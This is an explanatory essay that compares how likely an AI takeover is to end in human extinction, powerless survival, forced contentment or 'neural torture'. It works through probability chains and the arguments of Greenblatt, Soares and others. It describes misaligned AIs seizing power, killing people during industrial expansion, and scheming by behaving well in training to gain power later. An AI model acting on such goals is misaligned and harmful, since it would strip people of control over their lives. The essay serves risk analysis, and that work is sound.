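# AI takeover and neural torture: how likely it is compared with extinction or human irrelevance

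## The outcomes being compared and the steps that lead to them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control of the world and people cannot take it back. The worry is usually about misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with their builders' intentions. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of this worry, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most writing on the subject is about whether humanity would die out. A smaller literature covers outcomes that many people would consider worse. For example, an AI with complete power over people and a goal that involved them might keep them alive and change their brains, which might cause them intense suffering for a very long time.

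Comparing the likelihood of neural torture with that of extinction or powerless survival requires more precise terms than public discussion of AI risk usually uses. Researchers often give a "p(doom)", their guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore expect very different things to happen to the people alive at the time.

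### The branches after a takeover

In the strict sense, an AI takeover has happened once misaligned AI systems hold effectively all power, against the wishes of their developers and everyone else. An AI that obeys a human dictator has not taken over, however bad the result. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, uses nearly the same definition but excludes two cases. In the first, AIs obtained their power by trading with humans and largely kept their side of the deals. In the second, digital successors of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

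Gradual dependence on AI is harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions. Takeover is the active kind, though a society that already depended heavily on AI would presumably be easier to take over.

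The possible fates of people afterwards form a tree:

```
Takeover
├── every human dies ........................... extinction
└── people survive
    ├── the AI leaves their brains alone ....... irrelevance
    └── the AI alters their brains without consent
        ├── pleasure, or approval of the AI .... forced contentment
        └── intense, long-lasting suffering .... neural torture
```

In the extinction outcome, every human dies as a result of the takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behaviour without any malevolence. They also argue that showing AI could wreck civilisation falls well short of showing it would kill everyone, because people live in scattered places and under different conditions, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

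If humanity becomes irrelevant, people survive but have no say in what happens, because the AI ignores them or leaves them a small share of resources. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a close equivalent, which they call permanent disempowerment, and note that it could coexist with material prosperity. The most comfortable version resembles what *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls "ikigai risks", after the Japanese word for a purpose in life. People are safe and well supplied but lack purpose because machines do everything better. The worst outcomes include the dystopian futures that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists, along with the complete marginalisation of humanity, among the results of a permanent loss of control. The paper expects these results to last indefinitely, and it also stresses that a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction.

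Extinction and irrelevance don't require an AI to act on people's minds, but the other two outcomes, forced contentment and neural torture, do. In forced contentment, the AI keeps people alive and alters their brains without consent so that they feel pleasure or approve of the AI. In neural torture, it keeps them alive and alters or stimulates their nervous systems in a way that makes them suffer intensely for a long time.

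Both are at least physically conceivable because electrical current can directly drive the brain's reward and pain circuits. Reward circuits mark things as worth seeking and generate the pleasure of getting them, while pain circuits register harm to the body and make it unpleasant enough that the animal acts to stop it. Rats will press a lever to stimulate their own reward areas, as *From Reward to Anhedonia-Dopamine Function in the Global Mental Health Context* recounts, and patients have reported pain when doctors stimulated parts of the insula, a region folded inside the cortex. Pleasure and reward are not quite the same, however, since *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces pleasure to a small, fragile circuit and wanting to a much larger one.

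Real outcomes would not fit the tree's branches so neatly. If an AI killed most people while taking power and ignored the rest, the outcome would belong under irrelevance, even though billions had died. If altered people suffered for a century and then died, neural torture would be a better label than extinction. An alteration that left people docile, with little pleasure or suffering, has no branch of its own and is closest to forced contentment.

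Redwood Research counts as dead anyone whom an AI has modified without informed consent, if the person would consider the change about as bad as death or worse, or if it turns them into somebody radically different. One example in its notes is an AI that rewires every brain to approve of it. By that rule, forced contentment or neural torture of the whole species would count as extinction. The rule is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much people now alive stand to lose, but an extinction figure based on it already includes some of the outcomes one would want to compare with extinction. The overlap is probably small, since the notes treat such outcomes as unlikely.

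### People now alive and future minds

The closest existing literature concerns suffering risks, or s-risks. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk as one that would bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering in Earth's history so far. Sotala and Gloor start from the ordinary idea that some fates are worse than death. In one survey they cite, most of the severely ill hospital patients who responded said this of being unable to get out of bed. Sotala and Gloor then extend the idea from individuals to civilisations.

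Other writers define s-risks differently. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than what exists today, which excludes present-day factory farming. *S-risks*, a talk from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, judges significance relative to all expected future suffering. Some people use the term only for outcomes worse than extinction, according to *‘S-risks’*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

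None of these definitions mentions people now alive, and the standard examples mostly leave them out. Baumann concentrates on animals and artificial minds because he considers risks to them more neglected. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, by DiGiovanni, refers to large numbers of future beings. Sotala and Gloor connect superintelligent AI with three kinds of suffering, all of which could happen after humans had died out. Worker programs might feel pain because pain is an efficient way to steer them. Simulated people might suffer when an AI studies and discards them. New minds might suffer in a universe run by an AI whose values are mostly right but seriously flawed.

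So most s-risks are not neural torture, and neural torture of everyone alive may not be an s-risk. About eight billion people are alive, while DiGiovanni puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion a year by 2020. If the farming of those animals falls short of Baumann's threshold, the suffering of every living person might too, unless it were extremely intense or lasted a very long time. The gap is wider on the relative measure. Sotala and Gloor quote an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. The present human population is less than one part in a quadrillion of that number, so even extreme suffering for everyone now alive could be small on this measure.

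The same evidence can change the probabilities of neural torture and s-risks in opposite directions. For example, evidence that a future AI would be indifferent to people should lower the estimate for neural torture and perhaps raise the estimate for s-risks. Indifference is a reason to expect that the AI would kill or ignore people rather than torture them. But Sotala and Gloor list indifference among the routes to s-risks, because an AI that gives no weight to suffering may create suffering minds whenever they are useful.

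Published judgements about s-risks therefore cannot substitute for judgements about neural torture. 80,000 Hours considers it very likely that the future contains some suffering, possibly far more than Earth has seen, and guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. Even if both views are correct, they imply almost nothing about what will happen to people now alive.

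### Probabilities given takeover

A conditional probability answers a question of the form "if a takeover happens, how likely is it that people end up in this branch?" An unconditional probability also takes into account that there may be no takeover. Because neural torture, in the sense above, can only follow a takeover, the two are related by a simple product:

P(neural torture) = P(takeover) × P(neural torture given takeover)

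To take invented figures, someone who sees a 20% chance of takeover, and a 1% chance of neural torture if takeover happens, should put the chance of neural torture at 0.2%, or one in 500. Probabilities that are conditional on takeover are easy to confuse with those that aren't, because people quote both as bare percentages. Redwood Research's guess of about 25% for extinction applies only if a takeover has already occurred. A typical p(doom) has no such condition, and it may also include catastrophes that humans cause with AI.

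The branches are best compared using their probabilities given takeover. The probability of takeover multiplies every branch equally, so it cancels out of any ratio between them. If extinction is fifty times as likely as neural torture given takeover, it is also fifty times as likely unconditionally, counting only extinction that results from takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that experts disagree greatly about loss of control and that some consider it implausible. People who disagree about this could still agree completely on how the branches compare. They would still disagree about how much these outcomes should worry a person alive today, because that depends a good deal on the probability of takeover.

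### The four steps to neural torture

Takeover alone does not lead to neural torture. Four further things have to be true, and they can carry one letter each:

- R: the AI's goal concerns human states, such as whether people approve, feel happy or behave in a certain way.
- K: the AI keeps living people.
- M: the AI alters their brains.
- S: the result is suffering.

The probability is then

P(neural torture given takeover) = P(R) × P(K given R) × P(M given R, K) × P(S given R, K, M)

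where every term on the right also supposes that the takeover has happened.

A failure at any step leads to a different outcome. If R fails, the AI's goal has nothing to do with how people feel or what they do, and they either die or live on without influence. If R holds but K fails, the AI has a goal about people but uses something other than existing people to meet it. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes imagines crude simulated humans who praise the AI around the clock. If the AI keeps existing people but doesn't alter their brains, perhaps because controlling their surroundings is enough to meet its goal, the outcome is a form of human irrelevance. If it alters their brains and the result is pleasure or approval, the outcome is forced contentment.

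Each probability after the first has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and this can change the estimates a great deal. Very few of the goals an AI might have would give it a reason to edit a human brain. But among AIs that have a goal about human feelings and have already kept people alive, the share with such a reason could be large. Someone who ignores this condition and gives every step a modest probability will get a tiny product, whatever the true probability is.

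The opposite mistake is to judge how likely the whole sequence is by how vividly one can picture it. Detail makes a story feel more believable, but adding a requirement can't make it more likely and usually makes it less so. Even if each of the four steps had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a one in sixteen chance, and it can never be more likely than its least likely step.

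Splitting the question up also shows which part of it each piece of evidence supports. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that support for one step of a pathway to catastrophe does not automatically extend to the whole pathway, and this warning applies fairly strongly here. An experiment in which a trained model pursues human approval is relevant to R. It does not establish whether a far more powerful system with that goal would keep anybody alive, and it is barely relevant to whether they would suffer.

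The chain covers only harm that follows from the AI's own goals. It leaves out human controllers who order cruelty, and suffering that an AI uses as a tool or a threat, both of which DiGiovanni discusses among the deliberate causes of s-risks. Either could cause the same suffering to people now alive, so the product of the four steps' probabilities is at best a lower bound on the chance that they suffer in this way.

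## The argument that an indifferent AI would have no reason to keep people

Keeping billions of people alive takes food, space and some attention, and altering their brains takes more, so an AI would presumably do this only if it served one of its goals. The indifference argument is that a misaligned AI's goals would probably have nothing to do with people, so it would kill or ignore them. If that is right, step R almost always fails, and neural torture is far less likely than extinction or irrelevance.

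The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An intelligent system can have almost any goal.
2. Few possible goals mention people.
3. More matter and energy help with almost any goal.
4. People are rarely the most efficient means to anything.
5. So an AI that has taken over will remove people or disregard them.

Premises 1 and 2, which concern whether the AI would be indifferent at all, are much harder to establish than premises 3 and 4, which concern what an indifferent AI would do. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues only that a truly indifferent AI would kill everyone. He acknowledges that a full case for extinction must also show that AI is unlikely to care about people.

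### What an indifferent AI would do

Living things contain a lot of usable energy. Soares points out that an indifferent AI could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as the biosphere holds more energy than the AI would use to collect it. Even if it left human bodies alone, it could kill everyone by enclosing the Sun in solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. People who had just built one superintelligence could also build another, which might be a serious rival. Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than guarding against this indefinitely.

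Premise 3 generalises the point about energy. It is usually called instrumental convergence, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes as the thesis that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. The paper cites a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues as a formal version. They proved that in many environments the best strategies for randomly chosen rewards tend to lead an agent towards states with more power, roughly those from which it could achieve many different things.

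Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal case nor the theorems establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support the usual argument for existential risk. This is mostly a reason to lower the probability of takeover.

Premise 3 could still fail after a takeover, because some goals need few resources. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, mentions goals that are easy to satisfy and goals that concern only the near future. For example, a person who mainly wants to win a timed chess game should not spend the time getting rich. Training may favour such goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, observes that rewarding a model for results a month away puts no direct pressure on it to care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion, although he suspects that longer tasks make very long-term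 goals somewhat more likely. Modest goals are probably rarer among AIs that take over than among AIs in general, since few modest goals would call for a takeover.

Premise 3, though, mostly affects how the probability divides between extinction and irrelevance, and has little effect on the likelihood of neural torture. An indifferent AI with modest needs would leave people alone, and the outcome would be irrelevance. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects in a comment on Soares's essay that sparing people would take very few resources, but this also has little bearing on neural torture.

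Premise 4 matters more, because an AI with a use for living people might keep them. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky defend it in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues that people would only slow a superintelligence down. In chess, a human working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone, and doctors who use AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. If a superintelligence needed a variety of perspectives, it could design artificial minds that were more diverse than humanity and cheaper to run. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* similarly argues that an AI that valued fascinating things could probably find or make better ones than people.

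These examples show that people would make poor colleagues for a superintelligence. They are less relevant to an AI that had just taken over but still lacked robots and needed human labor, though that need would presumably be temporary. It would also give the AI a reason to keep people working, which isn't the same as a reason to make them suffer for a long time.

Soares compares people with livestock. Humans keep cows partly because they cannot yet turn the same matter into something more useful. Horses lost most of their economic use to the car, and their numbers fell dramatically. The rest remain because some people like having them around. But owners who are fond of horses also breed, train and geld them, so being liked by a more powerful species does not guarantee being left unchanged.

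Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from an AI slightly fond of people. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they write that such an AI would probably want to edit the humans it preserved, much as nature lovers might remove agonising parasites from the wild if they could. They stress that their examples are not predictions, and they expect that no AI will care about people at all. But on their own account, premise 2 is the main reason not to expect a future of altered people.

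### Whether the AI would be indifferent

Premise 1 is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. The supplement's page on *Orthogonality* argues for this using the example of making tiny titanium cubes. A clever mind could work out how to make huge numbers of them if somebody paid it enough. Another mind could do the same calculations and act on them directly, making cubes without being paid. This second mind might pass any ethics exam, but its answers would not affect what it did.

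The orthogonality thesis is a good reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would inevitably reason its way to kindness. But it doesn't help us estimate probabilities, and the supplement acknowledges that the thesis doesn't show which goals are easy or hard to produce. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for moving from the modest claim that an agent can be intelligent without being benevolent to the much stronger claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and benevolence. The indifference argument needs something like the stronger claim, which premise 2 has to supply.

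Yudkowsky and Soares support premise 2 partly with an analogy to evolution, which favoured organisms that reproduce but led to humans who crave ice cream. They argue that training an AI to be nice might likewise leave it with strange purposes of its own. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that no engineer paused evolution to run tests and make changes. The analogy is also ambiguous about whether an AI would be indifferent to people. Ice cream is a distorted version of the sugar and fat that helped human ancestors survive. If AI goals go wrong in the same way, they might be distorted versions of what people wanted, and many of those would still involve people.

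The other support for premise 2 is the large number of things an AI could want. Turning that number into a probability requires a prior, which is a set of probabilities assigned before looking at the evidence. There are two main candidates for the prior.

### Treating all goals alike

An ignorance prior gives no possible goal special treatment. Tarsney (2025) defines one precisely in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* to test instrumental convergence. An agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1. The function comes from a symmetric probability distribution, so swapping the labels on the outcomes leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The agent also almost surely prefers some outcomes to others.

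Applied to neural torture, the symmetry condition gives a very simple result. Suppose there are N possible outcomes, and k of them contain living people whose brains the AI has altered so that they suffer. Every outcome is equally likely to be the AI's favourite, so

P(favourite outcome is neural torture) = k / N

This fraction depends on how we list the outcomes, and symmetry gives us no basis for choosing a list. It is tiny if we list every way of arranging the matter in the solar system, and one in four if we list the four branches that can follow a takeover.

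The longer list also creates a problem for premise 2 as stated. If every arrangement of matter gets its own random value, two arrangements that differ only in how people feel will almost certainly get different values. Nearly every goal would then "mention" people in a trivial sense, although very few would have people in their most preferred outcome.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the old difficulty of choosing a list with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Joining two random points on the circumference gives a probability of one third. Picking a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives one half. Picking a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint gives one quarter. Each method treats all its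 options equally, and the question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen.

Even a natural-looking list can give absurd results for neural networks. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Practically all of these functions fail on new problems. Counting them would suggest that the network could only memorise its examples, but such networks learn to add. Researchers can deliberately produce bad solutions by rewarding a network for failing on new examples, but ordinary training avoids them.

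Belrose and Pope's objection to the counting argument that supposedly shows AIs will scheme against their developers applies equally to one that supposedly shows AIs will be indifferent. The best reply is that goals differ from addition. Steven Byrnes argues in a comment on their essay that an AI that understood its situation could give the right answers in training whatever it ultimately wanted, because behaving well would be the best way to get power later. Training would then do little to shape its final goal, and a strange goal could survive. Byrnes accepts that counting provides negligible evidence if this kind of scheming is ruled out.

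The strength of the counting argument depends on when a model's goals form. If they form early, while the model is too simple to fake the goals that training rewards, training should shape them just as it shapes the ability to add. If the model becomes a capable schemer first, its goal could be almost anything. Even then, the goal would depend on the network's dispositions, and there is no particular reason to expect those to be spread evenly over every conceivable goal.

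### Weighting goals by simplicity

A simplicity prior avoids an even spread by giving more weight to goals that take less information to describe. If the shortest description of a goal is L bits long, its weight is roughly

P(goal) ≈ 2^−L

Each extra bit halves the probability. Suppose, for example, that it takes 200 bits to specify a scenario in which an AI preserves or emulates the people now alive and makes them suffer. That is only as much information as 25 characters of plain text, so 200 is probably too low. Even so, the prior is

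2^−200 ≈ 6 × 10^−61

A figure of 10^−61 would be far too confident as an estimate of the probability of neural torture given takeover. Every fairly complex goal has a tiny prior, and a goal-directed AI that has taken over must have one of these goals, so only comparisons between them are informative. If a goal about paperclips took 150 bits, it would be 2^50, or about 10^15, times as likely as the 200-bit scenario. That ratio is still enormous, but it is 45 orders of magnitude smaller than the original figure implies.

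The calculation also covers only one exact scenario, whereas step R includes every goal that concerns human states. R depends on these goals' combined share of the weight, which can't be inferred from the length of any single description. If one in a thousand 200-bit descriptions specified a goal about people, those goals together would have a thousandth of all the weight at that length.

The worst problem is that the number of bits depends on the description language. A translation program lets any general-purpose programming language imitate any other, so lengths in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for infinitely long data, but for a single goal it could be hundreds of bits. In a language with ready-made terms for a person, a brain and pain, the 200-bit scenario might take only 30 bits. Changing only the language would then raise its prior by a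 factor of 10^51, to about 10^−9.

No language is obviously the right one for measuring how simple a goal is. Belrose and Pope point out that a short description implies a high probability only if the language already gives short descriptions to likely things, in which case "simple" just means "likely". It would be surprising if a network trained on billions of pages of human writing needed a long description for the concept of a person. Titanium and prime numbers presumably have short descriptions too, so it's unclear whether accounting for this raises or lowers the overall probability of goals that involve people.

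Neither prior describes how companies make AI systems. Developers start with a network of random numbers, adjust it to predict text that people wrote, train it further on tasks that people chose, and abandon versions that nobody wants to use. In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, the post's author compares this with biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. Legs are still common among intelligent animals because of natural selection.

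A commenter who defends counting arguments accepts most of this. Using figures they admit are made up, the commenter gives a random superintelligent network an astronomically small chance of being friendly, but an average chance of perhaps 20% after training on human data and perhaps 50% after further training. So almost all the disagreement is about what training does, and the starting figure makes little difference.

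Grace is more optimistic about training. She observes that image generators almost never produce a face without a nose, though a child drawing from memory might forget it. She suspects that leaving out a whole component of human values is a similar mistake, which someone writing the values down by hand could easily make but a system that learns them from large amounts of data is unlikely to make. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share its trainers' values, since its real goals could be almost anything.

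If she is right, indifference should be fairly uncommon. That would be mostly good news, since an AI with nearly human values might never take over, or might treat people well if it did. But anyone estimating neural torture has to assume a misaligned takeover, and AIs whose learning went slightly wrong would have goals about people more often than AIs with random goals would. The same evidence could therefore make takeover less likely, but neural torture more likely if a takeover happens.

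### Whether similar concepts lead to similar goals

A more general objection to premise 2 is that neural networks appear less alien than the picture of a vast space of minds suggests. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it, networks represent things in more similar ways as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text, which suggests that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

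The evidence supports at least a weaker version. One common test takes an item, finds the items that each of two networks places nearest to it, and measures how much the two lists overlap. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this overlap is robust, but that researchers have not settled what exactly converges. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) finds the extent of the hypothesis unclear, although most results suggest that models trained for similar tasks sometimes converge. One proposed cause is that the standard training method tends to find structurally simple solutions, which usually work well on new data.

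If networks trained on the same world learn similar concepts, and these resemble human ones, then goals built from them may often resemble human goals. One essayist who finds this persuasive tried to calculate how likely it is that AI successors to humanity would create a future with nothing of value in it, as in the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The calculation gives six qualities a probability each:

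| Quality of the AI successors | Chance it is present | Chance it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% | 20% |
| There are separate minds, not just one | 90% | 10% |
| They care about each other | 99% | 1% |
| They get bored with repetition | 90% | 10% |
| They avoid tampering with their own reward signal | 80% | 20% |
| They keep learning | 90% | 10% |

Multiplying the middle column gives about 46% for a future with all six qualities, which the essayist lowers to a third because the list is incomplete. Multiplying the last column gives the chance that all six are missing:

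0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 4 × 10^−7

The essayist concedes that this seems a little extreme, that the inputs are round guesses made without much confidence, and that readers should not take the result literally.

There are stronger reasons to distrust the calculation. The 99% for caring about each other applies only if the AIs want to have fun, but the last column describes a future in which they mostly don't. It also describes a future with only one mind, which has no others to care about. Removing that factor raises the answer a hundredfold, to 4 × 10^−5. The multiplication also assumes that an AI that lacks one quality is no more likely to lack the next, but a single cause could easily remove several. For example, the essayist thinks that an AI is less likely to be conscious the more it relies on brute search through possible plans, and such an AI might also have no capacity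 for boredom. If the qualities were always absent together, the answer could be as high as 10% with the same inputs.

More importantly for premise 2, the calculation doesn't measure how AIs would treat people. A galaxy of conscious, curious AIs that cared deeply about each other would score well on all six qualities even if they had killed every human. The calculation's result therefore isn't the probability that an AI would be indifferent to humanity, and subtracting it from one doesn't give the probability of R.

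The essayist also accepts the main reply to the argument from shared concepts, which is that sharing concepts doesn't settle which goal an AI pursues. A vaccine researcher and someone building a biological weapon may understand a virus in almost exactly the same way. Likewise, two networks could share a detailed concept of human happiness while one pursued happiness and the other made titanium cubes. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say they mostly expect that AIs won't pick up preferences from whatever concepts appear in their training data. They suspect that people's apparent tendency to care a little about almost anything they hear of is a human quirk, possibly related to peer pressure and a tribal past.

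The reply makes a convincing point, but it doesn't restore premise 2. Shared concepts make it easy for a network to represent goals about people, and whether it acquires such goals then depends on what its training rewards. Developers give models considerable reward for pleasing people, and random goals would not reflect that.

Someone who accepts everything Soares says about indifferent AIs, and is 90% sure that the AI would be indifferent, should put the probability of neural torture given takeover at 10% at most, and usually far lower because of the three later steps. They could lower that limit to one in a million this way only if they were nearly certain what a future AI will want, and neither prior can justify that certainty.

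## Whether people would die or survive without power

An AI with no interest in people could kill them or leave them alone. The difference matters a lot for estimating the chance of neural torture, because an AI can torture only people it has kept alive, though the two outcomes count as much the same in the indifference argument. In his notes on takeover deaths for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate how likely each outcome is. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but they show fairly clearly which assumptions the answer depends on.

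### How a takeover could kill people

Greenblatt expects deaths from the takeover itself and from the industrial expansion that follows. He thinks AIs are unlikely to actively want to kill people or change them drastically, and this possibility adds only about 4 percentage points to his estimate of the chance of extinction.

The number of deaths in the takeover itself depends largely on how powerful the AI is. A weak AI might have to kill most of the population to win, and might keep killing afterwards because people still threatened it. A much stronger one could win with few deaths, and might want human allies for a while. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could add to the death toll. Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover kills about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

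One commenter on the notes thinks deliberate extermination is much more likely. The commenter argues that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that an engineered virus would end these worries once the AI had enough robots to do without people. Greenblatt replies that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. The comparison is weak in one respect, because coup leaders usually want a population to govern, or at least a country that others will trade with. It works better before the AI has won, when mass killing would alert everyone and provoke resistance.

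Partial outcomes may also be rarer than these averages suggest. John Clark Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He argues that people would fight desperately if the oceans were about to boil, so the AI would have to defeat them completely. Hospitals, power grids and armies also keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise steeply. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison fits a planet less well, because people live in many places and a disaster that kills everyone in one place may miss another.

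### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk to industrial expansion. An AI that built as fast as it could might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart. Like Soares, he expects that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone.

The reason wouldn't have to be strong, though. The AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the AI by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose some resources by waiting, because the expansion of the universe gradually carries distant galaxies out of reach, but this happens over billions of years, so a month makes very little difference. Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under one billionth of everything the AI could eventually use. Preserving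 the Earth's environment as well would take more, though probably still less than a billionth, while scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth. Christiano gives a similar range, from a billionth to a trillionth, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*

Whether a billionth is cheap depends on how the AI's preferences work. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. To avoid killing eight billion people, this AI would give up at most

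8 × 10^9 / 1,000 = 8 million stars

That is more than enough if sparing people means giving up only the solar system. But the Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars, and a billionth of everything within reach could easily amount to a whole galaxy. If the AI lost one galaxy like ours to the delay, it would kill everyone, because sparing them would mean giving up more than ten thousand times as much as it gained.

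So an AI that puts a fixed value on people might kill them all to save a month, whereas one willing to spend a fixed share of its wealth on them would spare them even if the share were a billionth. Greenblatt has the fixed share in mind. He asks his critics to imagine humans meeting aliens who want to go on living on their own planet, and suggests that humans wouldn't kill them or do anything as bad. This seems a reasonable guess about humans, but it is much harder to say whether AIs would have preferences of the same form, and his estimate depends a good deal on this.

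### How the figures combine

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. An impatient AI might refuse to wait a month. An AI might neglect to save people, as human organisations tend to handle very low priorities badly even when they take little effort. Several AIs might also be racing each other to industrialise, and none could safely slow down.

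Christiano thinks a conflict of this last kind is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. He explains under *But why would the AI kill us?* that going a few days faster hardly increases the AIs' total resources but can give one of them a much larger share. He thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause of extinction than a war between AIs, a weak AI's attempt to win power, or an AI with some positive preference that conflicts with human survival.

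Greenblatt's first two inputs give the chance that a small motive exists and is enough:

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

He rounds this to 70%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, meaning one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would probably overcome the obstacles. Allowing for this lowers the 20% to about 15%:

0.85 × (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.72

Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all, so he ends up with about a 75% chance that most people survive the expansion. In the remaining 25%, a high fraction of people die, and 15 of those 25 percentage points are extinction. The 15% is also the chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone, which fits his view that everybody would then die. Adding the extinction risks from expansion, the takeover itself and active motives gives

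15% + 5% + 4% = 24%

or roughly the 25% he reports. The sum slightly overcounts, since humanity can only die out once. If the three risks were independent the answer would be between 22% and 23%, but the difference hardly matters with inputs this rough.

For expected deaths, he guesses that about 35% of people die if there is no extinction. The total is then

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

or about half of everyone alive. Extinction here means that the takeover kills everyone within 300 years, so a decline that took a thousand years would count as survival.

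The 85% affects the result more than any other input. Even if the other obstacles were twice as serious, most people would still have a better than even chance of surviving the expansion. But if a motive to spare people is improbable, the result is close to the conclusion of the indifference argument.

### Where a small motive could come from

Training might leave the AI caring slightly about people, or somebody else might pay it to keep them alive. In the comments, Greenblatt attributes perhaps 40% of his confidence to care and 60% to trade. He puts the chance that the AI cares enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on people at about 35%. He puts the chance that trade would supply a sufficient incentive at about 75%, provided that the AI is interested in the unusual kinds of trade described below and nobody pays more for a different outcome. If care and trade were independent,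 and the AI met both conditions, the chance that at least one applied would be

1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 0.84

This is almost exactly his original 85%. But the total should be lower, because the conditions on trade might not hold and because he accepts that care and trade are correlated. Evidence that humans wouldn't bother to rescue distant strangers would count against both. He has become somewhat less optimistic since he wrote the notes, and now thinks there is perhaps a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills most people.

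The simplest trade would be with aliens that the AI meets later and that would offer something in exchange for living humans. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act on that prediction. For example, a civilisation that had kept control of its own AI might simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that treat people well. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would have some reason to spare its makers.

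Even if such buyers exist, they may not want people to go on living as they do now. Commenters on the notes point out that the AI could scan everyone's brain, store the scans and wait for offers, which would let it sell to almost any buyer. Greenblatt agrees that a stored copy that never runs is dead, but he expects that anyone with a motive to run it would, because doing so would take so few resources. He would also be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people about as bad as killing them. Soares accepts that an AI could plausibly sell stored brain-states to aliens, but he doesn't think people have this in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't just leave them alone.

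The commenter who proposed the units of value gives at most a 10% to 15% chance that an AI would care about people even a little. They assign about 1% to preferences left by training, 1% to acausal trade with humans in parallel branches of history, and 5% to 10% to aliens, which adds up to between 7% and 12%. The figure for training is low because they think a great deal of alignment work would have to succeed before an AI cared about people for their own sake, and such an AI would not have taken over.

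This is a good argument against expecting strong care from an AI that has seized power, but a weaker one against expecting slight care. An AI could be misaligned enough to take over and still be somewhat reluctant to kill, just as many human conquerors have not exterminated the people they conquered. The disagreement matters a great deal to the risk of extinction. If the chance that the AI has a motive to spare people is 15% rather than 85%, and an AI without one kills everybody, as Greenblatt assumes, the chance of extinction from industrial expansion alone rises from 15% to 85%.

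### Whether an AI would be slightly kind

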